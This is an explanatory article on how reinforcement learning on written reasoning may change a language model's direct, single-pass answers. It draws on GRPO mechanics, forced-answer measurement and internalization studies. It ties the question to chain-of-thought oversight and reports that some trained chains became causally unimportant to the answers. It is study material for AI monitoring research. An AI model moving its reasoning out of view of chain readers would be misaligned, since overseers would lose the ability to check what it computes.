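# How reinforcement learning on written reasoning could change what a language model answers in a single pass

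## How reasoning training works and what a single pass is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make attempts that passed the check more likely. The written reasoning is called a chain of thought, or chain for short, and the training is called reasoning RL.

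A reasoning model uses the same weights when it answers without writing out any reasoning first. Suppose a user asks it for 17 × 24 and the software lets it write only the result. Reasoning training has changed the weights that produce this answer, but the model never practiced answering this way during that training. Its direct answers might improve along with its written reasoning, get worse from lack of practice, or stay about the same.

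The main argument for overseeing models by reading their chains of thought is that a model of the usual design has to write down any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this argument. If training moved more of this step-by-step reasoning out of the chain and into the immediate answer, an overseer would have less to read. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

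### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. A single pass is one trip of the input through the stack, which yields one token.

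A language model has the same number of layers for every question. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba used repeatedly in experiments on this subject, has 36. A longer input gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Ceiling of a Task* as width without depth, because information can travel at most as many steps in one pass as there are layers. A calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result must therefore fit within those layers, and some calculations are too long for any fixed number of layers.

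The model can get around this limit by writing. After each pass, the software appends the new token to the input, and the next pass starts at the bottom layer with that token in view. Later passes can also look up the internal vectors of earlier positions, but always from a lower layer to a higher one. Only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A chain of a thousand tokens therefore gives the model a thousand passes in sequence, each able to build on what the earlier ones wrote.

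Having intermediate results in the prompt can make a language model much more accurate at addition. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the prompt stopped at the equals sign. In the other, it also included the running partial sums, leaving only one addition to do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 5% of the sums right in the first condition and 96% in the second, and the gains across the eleven models ranged from about 28 to about 94 percentage points. Because the experimenters supplied the partial sums, the gap measures the benefit of having them, but not whether a model would have produced them unaided. The first condition also didn't forbid working after the equals sign, so its low scores may, if anything, overstate how well the models add without intermediate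 steps.

A direct answer of one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, takes exactly one pass. A longer answer takes a few more. He et al. treat the number of extra passes as constant, which is reasonable as long as answer length does not grow with the problem's difficulty.

### One step of reasoning RL

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less compute-intensive variant of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several attempts at the same question.

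The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as described in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens each. A rule-based program scored every response. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, so a response with good reasoning and a wrong final answer scored no better on accuracy than nonsense.

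GRPO next turns the rewards into advantages. If the $G$ responses to a question have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four responses is right and all four follow the required format, the format reward cancels out and the remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If three were right and one wrong, each right response would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success on a hard question more strongly than a routine success on an easy one.

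If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how learning stagnates when the sampled responses are too similar. In an extreme case, He et al. first trained a small network on chains until it solved every problem, and reinforcement learning then left it unchanged.

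The last part of the step adjusts the weights. In the token-by-token form that *DAPO* (2025) sets out, GRPO gives token $t$ of response $i$ the score

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

It averages the scores over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, and moves the weights to raise that average. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current weights give to token $t$ divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the response. The two probabilities can differ because the training software reuses each large batch of samples for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and made sixteen updates from them. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once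 the ratio passes that range in the favoured direction. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

On the first update after sampling every ratio is 1, and leaving the penalty aside, the direction in which the weights move is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_i$ for the $i$-th response, $|o_i|$ for its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probability for a token given the question $q$ and the tokens before it. In plain words, as in the account in *COPO* (2025), the update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. It does so indiscriminately. The description of GRPO in *FIPO* (2026) stresses that every token of a response receives the same advantage, whatever it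 contributed to the result. In the example above, the +1.73 goes to the decisive step, to the false start that the model later corrected, and to the punctuation.

Although the procedure is crude, it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training.

### Why any effect on direct answers is indirect

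DeepSeek's prompt template instructed the model to reason first and then answer, and the format reward reinforced this order. Ordinary reasoning RL has the same structure, so the model never has to answer immediately during this training. When a response that ends in the correct answer is rewarded, the update raises the probability of the answer's tokens given the question *and the whole chain of reasoning before them*. The objective doesn't include the probability of the same answer given the question alone.

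It can still move, since the same weights determine both. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, and let $\ell(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, \text{no chain})$ be the log-probability of giving it directly. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ (a small number that sets the size of the step) takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g$. To first order,

$$\ell(\theta + \eta g) - \ell(\theta) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta),\, g \big\rangle.$$

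This is the standard Taylor expansion from calculus. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step that improves the chains also improves the direct answer. If the sum is zero, the step doesn't change the direct answer, and if it is negative, the step makes the direct answer worse.

A network with two weights can illustrate all three cases. Suppose the direct answer's gradient is (1, 2). An RL gradient of (3, −1) gives an inner product of 3 − 2 = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the log-probability rises by 0.01, which makes the answer about 1% more likely. An RL gradient of (2, −1) gives an inner product of zero, and one of (3, −2) gives −1. Gradients in a real model have billions of entries, and DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.000003, so a single step does very little. Thousands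 of steps can add up if the inner product keeps the same sign. The gradients change as the weights do, so the inner product has to be recomputed at each step. Most optimizers also rescale the gradient before applying it, and the calculation then uses the actual change in the weights instead of $\eta g$.

Substituting the formula for $g$ into the inner product gives a sum with one term for every token of every sampled chain, weighted by the advantage of the response containing it. A token that completes "17 × 24 = 408" in the middle of a chain may well use the same weights that would produce 408 directly, while the word "wait" at the start of a second look at the problem may use almost none of them. People who disagree about what reasoning RL does to direct answers largely disagree about which kind of token dominates the sum, and the formula alone doesn't determine that.

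Measuring direct answers also takes some care, because log-probability and accuracy can change differently. A correct answer can become more likely but remain less likely than a wrong one whose probability rose more. Or training may make the model so likely to begin a chain of reasoning that the probability of *every* immediate answer falls, even though the model is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

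### Forcing a direct answer

The usual method is to force the model to answer. Reasoning models write their chain of reasoning in a thinking block, which markers separate from the reply. He et al. let the model fill this block as usual, then overwrote its contents, closed it, and added the opening words of an answer line so that the model had to continue with the answer. They also blocked the marker that would open a new thinking block, allowed at most 64 more tokens, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

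The simplest option is to delete the chain, and accuracy without it is called empty-chain accuracy. But deleting the chain removes its length along with its content, and a model might be sensitive to length alone. So He and colleagues also tried replacing the chain with filler (one neutral token repeated to the length of the original chain), random tokens, or repeated copies of the question. None of these replacements contains any of the original chain's reasoning.

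Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used a stricter form on multiple-choice questions. They ended the reasoning by force, generated exactly one token, and read off the probabilities of the answer letters at that point, which makes the result the product of a single pass in the literal sense. They tested three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models:

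| Benchmark | Answer options | Accuracy with empty chain | Accuracy with full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions) | 4 | 30.8–42.3% | 49.0–73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from many fields) | up to 10 | 40.4–50.4% | 61.1–79.4% |

The empty-chain scores are above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond and far above chance on MMLU-Pro. Direct answers therefore reflect skill, which training could improve or weaken.

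The choice of replacement text affects the measured accuracy. In the experiments of Ballon and colleagues, random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by no more than about four points from the empty-chain level, so length by itself had little effect. A chain from a different question lowered accuracy by as much as 18 points, presumably because the model used the irrelevant material, so this replacement would understate what the model can do in a single pass. The original chain with its tokens in random order would overstate it, since some of the content survives the shuffling, and it raised accuracy by up to 11 points. Scores can also differ between neutral replacements. One Qwen3-8B model that He and colleagues had trained with GRPO scored 0.157 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with random tokens in the block and 0.274 with an empty one. A difference of that size could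 hide a modest effect of training, so a comparison of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) has to use the same replacement throughout.

Forced answers can also fail because of format. Ballon and colleagues recorded how much probability went to tokens that were not answer letters, which is useful because a model may be likely to produce something else at that point. In three of the 22 checkpoints that He and colleagues evaluated, the forced answer was equally accurate whatever the thinking block contained, even the full chain of reasoning, and they excluded those three from their main comparison. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that its direct answers have become worse.

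### Why no-think scores measure something else

Many models have a setting that turns off thinking, but this doesn't ensure a direct answer because the model can still write out its working in the reply. Qwen3, for example, is a hybrid model with a thinking mode and a no-think mode. In no-think mode, the chat software inserts an empty thinking block before the model begins its reply. The forced-answer protocol often starts from the same empty block, but it requires the model to state its answer immediately.

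A model in no-think mode can still write a great deal. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured no-think replies to 90 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B's replies averaged about 2,700 tokens before any further training and about 7,200 after GRPO in no-think mode, while its accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. (In thinking mode, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens.) A reply of 7,200 tokens takes 7,200 passes in sequence, and each pass can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, so the rise in accuracy is no evidence that the model got better at answering in a single pass. Zhu and colleagues trace much of the gain to thinking leakage, the return of thinking-mode habits in no-think mode.

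The same caution applies to published scores for "non-thinking" models. Unless the evaluation forced an immediate answer, an improvement may come from the model writing out more reasoning in its visible reply. Comparisons between finished products are also hard to interpret, because developers rarely apply reasoning RL alone. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also went through supervised training on a mixture of reasoning and non-reasoning examples, so any change in its direct answers could come from that training.

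### Four accounts

Each of the four accounts of how reasoning RL affects direct answers is in effect a claim about the inner product above, at least on average over many steps and questions. It has to be positive under spillover and amortization and negative under atrophy, and it should be close to zero under mode control.

- Spillover: direct answers improve because they run on the same weights as the chains.
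- Amortization: the model comes to produce at once the results that it first reached by writing.
- Atrophy: reliance on written steps weakens the skill of answering without them.
- Mode control: training changes when and how the model uses written reasoning, and leaves the computation inside a single pass about as it was.

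## The view that shared weights improve direct answers too

The argument for spillover starts from the fact that a model produces each token of a chain in a single pass, just as it does a one-token direct answer. The chain is in effect a series of direct answers to easier questions. For example, a model working on 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. It shows no working for 17 × 4, so it has to compute 68 in the one or two passes that produce those digits.

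Reasoning RL rewards a chain when its final answer is right, and the final answer is usually right only if the small steps are. Chains containing 17 × 4 = 68 will earn positive advantages more often than chains containing 17 × 4 = 78, so training makes the correct product more likely. The model should then also do better when a user asks for 17 × 4 and allows no working, provided that it multiplies with the same weights in both settings. The same argument applies to recalling a date or correctly reading a condition in a word problem.

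The gain in direct answers may still be small, because errors compound along a chain. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each independently right with probability 0.95, and the model never corrects a mistake. The whole chain is then right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If the probability for each step rises to 0.97, the probability for the whole chain rises to about 0.54. An 18-point gain in written reasoning would then come with a two-point gain on a direct question that needs one such step, which an experiment could easily miss.

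A chain can also improve without any of its steps becoming more reliable. The model may learn to check its work, try a second method, or split a hard step into two easy ones, which reduces what each pass has to do. None of these habits helps when it has to answer at once. After a long chain, the model can often give its final answer by copying a number it has already written, so rewarding those last tokens mostly trains copying. The argument from shared steps is strongest for short calculations and single facts, and much weaker for problems the model can solve only by writing.

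### A toy model with three parameters

A model with three parameters shows what spillover requires. Let $s$ be a skill that both modes use, $c$ a skill that only written reasoning uses, and $d$ one that only direct answers use. Accuracy in each mode is

$$p_{\text{chain}} = \sigma(s + c), \qquad p_{\text{direct}} = \sigma(s + d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $s = 0$, $c = 0$ and $d = -0.847$, the model gets 50% of questions right with a chain and 30% without one. Training on chains changes $s$ and $c$ equally, since both enter $p_{\text{chain}}$ in the same way, and does not change $d$. If $s$ and $c$ each rise by 0.2, chain accuracy becomes $\sigma(0.4)$, about 60%. Direct accuracy becomes $\sigma(-0.647)$, about 34%, an improvement of four percentage points even though the model never practiced direct answers.

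This is an illustration with invented numbers, and the spillover is built into it. Two small changes to the assumptions remove or reverse it:

| Assumption | Chain accuracy | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $c$ each rise by 0.2 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.34 |
| $c$ rises by 0.4 and $s$ stays put | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| $s$ and $c$ each rise by 0.2, but $s$ counts with weight −0.5 in direct answers | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.28 |

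Measuring only the written reasoning would not distinguish these cases. Training on written reasoning can change direct answers because both use the same weights. The size of the change depends on how much of the update goes into shared skills, and the change helps only if those skills are useful for answering directly.

### Tasks on which the chain did no work

The closest thing to experimental support comes from tasks where models learned to reason in writing but hardly used what they wrote. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model that had not yet gone through reasoning RL.

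They scored the chains in two ways. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. Yu and colleagues cut a chain of $T$ tokens after its first $k$ tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had given with the full chain. They repeated this for every $k$ and computed

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

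JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A Bernoulli distribution describes an event that either happens or doesn't. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 no matter how early the chain is cut, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the chain and 0.9 from then on, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

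Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues deleted the stated answer from the chain and asked another model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to its result, once with the original question and once without it. A chain scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't.

Training often made the chains matter less. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. To test whether the models needed chains at all, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but told them to answer directly and gave them no tokens for thinking. On the tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the chain-trained models' average accuracy was 0.053 lower than that of the direct-trained models, while on the remaining tasks it was 0.18 higher.

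The small difference on the first group shows that a model can learn these tasks about as well without a chain, but it doesn't show that the chain-trained models learned to answer without one. Yu and colleagues did not give those models the direct-answer prompt, which would have tested this. The low CIR scores provide some of the missing evidence. A model whose answer stays the same when most of its chain is missing must be getting that answer from the question or from the first few tokens of the chain. On eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, average CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during training while accuracy rose to about 0.3. The simplest explanation is that training with a chain had improved the models' ability to answer directly.

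It is less clear that this counts as spillover from *reasoning*. In some runs the chains had shrunk to almost nothing. A Llama model trained on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up filling its thinking block with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the example in its instructions. When a chain has no content, rewarding the answer that follows is nearly the same as rewarding a direct answer. The gradient for the answer's tokens then almost matches the gradient of the direct answer's log-probability, so their inner product is positive unless the gradients are zero.

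GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response strengthens this effect, because it gives each token of a short response more influence on the weights. Ten answer tokens are two-thirds of a 15-token response but 1% of a 1,000-token response. If a model has stopped writing out its steps, reinforcement learning therefore trains its direct answers almost as it would if the task were immediate recall. This doesn't happen when a model writes long, useful chains, but the spillover account requires an effect in that case too.

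The results for useful chains leave that question open. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, RL raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56 and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, so the answers had come to depend more on the chains. But CIR rises whenever the gap between early and final answers widens, which can happen when the chains get better and direct answers stay the same or improve a little.

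Answering directly also seems to have had limits on the eight low-scoring tasks. When Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few hundred worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, the same RL procedure reached considerably higher accuracy, roughly 0.5 to 0.63, and the chains became important to the answers. Some of these tasks also ask for a whole grid or matrix, so even a "direct" answer spans many tokens, and the model can use the first entries to work out the later ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about answering without a written explanation than about what the model can compute in one pass.

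### Transfer from training without a thinking block

A second experiment shows skills moving between modes, though in the opposite direction. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, inserted an empty thinking block after every question during RL and then tested the models with normal thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B in three stages, with replies limited to about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The averages below cover two years of AIME, a harder set called BeyondAIME, and GPQA Diamond:

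| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens | Accuracy with empty block | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.5% | 18,600 | 25.8% | 4,800 |
| After stage 1 | 60.8% | 13,800 | 36.5% | 3,000 |
| After stage 3 | 63.9% | 15,300 | 60.0% | 9,900 |

The model never used its thinking block during this training, yet it became slightly more accurate with thinking and reached its answers in fewer tokens. On a broader average that also included coding and instruction following, accuracy with thinking rose from 60.3% to 63.8%. Ordinary RL with thinking, given the same amount of compute, left it at 60.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because generating long chains of thought takes so much compute that ordinary training ran for only 20 steps, compared with 220 without the thinking block.

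Xu and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on experiments with a smaller, 1.5-billion-weight model. The share of steps containing phrases such as "let me check" rose and fell in a similar pattern in both modes, which suggests that the habit of checking carried over. They also compared the weight changes with those from ordinary RL. The cosine similarity between the two, which measures how closely their directions match, increased during training in nearly all layers.

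Transfer between two modes should work in both directions, at least for small steps from the same starting weights. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of expected reward in the first and second modes. A small step of size $\eta$ along $a$ changes the reward in the second mode by about $\eta\langle b, a\rangle$, and an equal step along $b$ changes the reward in the first mode by about $\eta\langle a, b\rangle$. These quantities are equal, so if training in one mode helps the other, the reverse holds as well.

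The conclusion does not follow here because neither mode consists of direct answers. Even with an empty thinking block, the trained model wrote 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per reply. It practiced written reasoning outside the thinking block and then used that skill inside it. The thinking-leakage experiments of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the modes overlap in this way. Transfer between two kinds of written reasoning provides no evidence about the inner product with the gradient of a forced answer.

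Even if Xu and colleagues had trained on true direct answers, the symmetry would be weak evidence that training on chains noticeably improves direct answers. Suppose the gradient for direct answers is (1, 0) and the gradient for chains is (1, 10), where the first weight serves both and the second serves only chains. The inner product is 1, so a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on either one improves the other by $\eta$. The step on direct answers improves direct answers by $\eta$ as well, but the step on chains improves chains by $101\eta$. Training on single passes could therefore visibly improve chains, which are made of passes, while training on chains had almost no visible effect on direct answers. The symmetry also holds only for small steps from the same weights, so it can fail over a full training run.

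### What the weight changes reveal

The spillover account assumes that RL changes weights that direct answers also use. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that most weights had not changed, including 86% of those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, left only 6–15% unchanged in the models they examined.

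The changes were spread too widely for RL to have built a small, separate reasoning module that direct answers could bypass. Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. A direct answer goes through all of those matrices too. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to the matrices were nearly full-rank, meaning that they act along almost every direction an input could take. Such a change affects nearly all inputs, although it may affect some far more than others.

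An update to weights that a model uses for both written reasoning and direct answers can still affect mainly one of the two. If training changes a matrix by $\Delta W$, the output for an input vector $h$ changes by $\Delta W h$, which depends on $h$. The vectors inside the network are different when the model is partway through a chain of reasoning than when it has to answer at once, so training could strongly alter the output for the first kind of vector and barely alter it for the second. Knowing which weights changed is therefore not enough to tell how much the update affects direct answers.

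The apparent sparsity is also partly due to rounding. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with limited precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an optimizer moves a weight by a millionth per step, the stored value changes only after about sixty steps in the same direction. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a study of forgetting, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), for the finding that the sparsity mostly disappears when weights are stored with 32-bit precision.

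The visible changes keep occurring in the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain why. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights (the number changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either) was about 0.58, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model. Each weight matrix amplifies inputs more along some directions than others, and the directions it amplifies most are its principal directions. Supervised fine-tuning changed these directions, but RL mostly avoided them. Restricting RL to the weights most closely tied to the principal directions made the results much worse, while training only small weights away from those directions came close to ordinary RL.

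If the skills behind direct answers depend largely on the principal directions, which is plausible but unproven, RL would leave most of those skills intact. That would be evidence against both severe atrophy and large spillover, since spillover requires training to improve the computations that direct answers use.

The size of the update has the same two-sided implication. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, the change in the direct answer's log-probability can be no larger, to first order, than

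$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|.$$

This limit applies to both gains and losses, so a small update is not evidence for spillover in particular. A small update can still have a large effect, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME shows, because the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

Researchers also say that RL keeps a model's behavior close to that of the starting model. Zhu and colleagues, summarizing earlier research in their leakage study, write that RL therefore causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates to a related cause, training on text the model was already likely to write. In one of their tests, supervised training on a model's own correct responses also left about 90% of the weights unchanged, so the source of the text may matter more than the choice of RL.

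GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model covers only the responses sampled during training, which contain chains of reasoning and no forced direct answers. A model could therefore stay close to its starting point on those chains while its direct answers drift further, for better or worse. Testing for such drift requires forcing direct answers from checkpoints saved before, during and after training.

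## The view that successful reasoning becomes intuition

The amortization account goes further than spillover. It is the view that whole chains of reasoning, not just the small steps in them, can turn into direct answers.

The name comes from amortized inference, an idea from statistics and machine learning. Some problems need a large computation for every new input. A researcher can run that computation on many inputs and train a network to output the results directly for new ones. Training takes a lot of computing, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is spread over all the later uses.

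Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a definition that fits chains of thought. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be what a network with weights $\theta$ outputs in one call on input $x$, and let $P(h_\theta)(x)$ be the output of a slower procedure that may call the network many times. New weights $\theta'$ internalize the procedure if

$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

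and one call with the new weights takes less time than the procedure did. For a chain, the procedure is to generate $T$ tokens and keep only the last one. Few real networks will agree with their own chains on every input, so Tsilivis and colleagues also define a looser version, in which the fast and slow systems need only have nearly the same average error on some distribution of questions. Two systems can meet that standard and still get different questions wrong.

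### Where the idea comes from

Game-playing programs have long worked this way. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored positions with a formula, and it could score a position more accurately by looking a few moves ahead and applying the formula there. The program adjusted the formula so that its immediate score came closer to the look-ahead score.

In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber named the modern form of this method Expert Iteration. A tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game, acts as the expert, and a neural network acts as the apprentice. The network's predictions of good moves guide the search, the search finds better moves, and the network learns to predict those. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same loop for Go that year, and its successor AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi.

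The training target in AlphaGo Zero is explicit. For a position $s$, the network gives each move $a$ a probability $p_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the search returns improved probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss then pushes the network toward the second move, and it does so when the network has seen only the board and none of the search. A second part of the loss trains the network to predict who will win. As Tsilivis and colleagues point out, the better network makes the next round of search stronger as well, so the search isn't made redundant. It starts from a better place.

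### The term that reasoning RL lacks

The analogy with reasoning RL is tempting. The chain plays the part of the search, and the direct answer plays the part of the network's first suggestion. To complete the analogy, training would need a loss on the direct answer. If $\hat y$ is the answer that the model reached by writing, that loss would be

$$L_{\text{direct}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, \text{no chain}).$$

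When $\hat y$ is correct, lowering this loss is the same as raising $\ell$, the log-probability of the correct direct answer. A small gradient step raises $\ell$ by about $\eta\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|^2$, which can't be negative.

AlphaGo Zero trains its network to match the result of a search without giving it the search as input. Ordinary reasoning RL has no equivalent loss term, because it trains the answer's tokens only as the continuation of a chain that remains in the model's context.

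Reasoning RL does amortize a search, though a different one. If a model solves a problem in one chain out of four, a user who samples 16 chains and can recognize a correct one has a 99% chance of finding one ($1 - 0.75^{16}$). Training on the successful chains makes the model more likely to write a good one at the first attempt, so writing a single chain can take the place of sampling and checking many. This turns search into habit, which may explain why the comparison with AlphaGo Zero seems so natural, but the model's habit is still to write out its reasoning.

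### Compression as a training goal

Several research groups have added the missing term on purpose. Their results show how much reasoning a network can compress into a single pass and what kind of training this requires.

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher model that wrote out its steps. As it wrote, the teacher produced a grid of internal vectors, one for each layer at each token of the chain. The researchers took the vectors along the grid's diagonal, one per layer, from the lowest layer at the start of the chain to the highest layer at its end. They trained a student model to produce the answer from those vectors, then trained another network, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair to answer correctly.

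A problem may have several valid solutions. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and these produce different internal vectors. An emulator trained to minimize squared error would predict their average, which matches neither solution, so Deng and colleagues had the emulator choose among several candidate vectors for word problems. Each multiplication problem had only one set of steps, so they didn't need this for multiplication.

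With this method, GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, got 96% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right, compared with 2% after ordinary training on questions and answers. It got 22% right on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems. The combined system writes no steps, but it runs both an emulator and the student, so its answers take more computation than a single pass through the original network.

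Six months later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and the emulator ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Their method, stepwise internalization, first trains a model to write the full chain and then deletes the chain a little at a time. If the chain is $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and the schedule has removed $s$ tokens so far, the loss is

$$-\log P_\theta(y,\, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

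When $s$ reaches $m$, only the answer $y$ is left, and the loss has become the missing term. For 12 × 34, the chain contains the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits reversed, and takes six tokens. The model first learns to write all six tokens, then only the last five, and so on until it has to write 408 directly after the question.

| Model and task | Writes a chain | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalization |
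|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The final models answer without writing out their reasoning first. In nine-digit multiplication, however, the answer is about 18 digits long, and the model writes the last digit first, as a person does on paper, so it can use each digit to work out the next. GSM8K answers are only about a token long, which makes them better evidence about a single pass. On GSM8K, the final models beat answers-only training by 17 points for GPT-2 Small and 13 for Mistral 7B but only three for Phi-3, and all three remained well below their accuracy with a written chain of reasoning.

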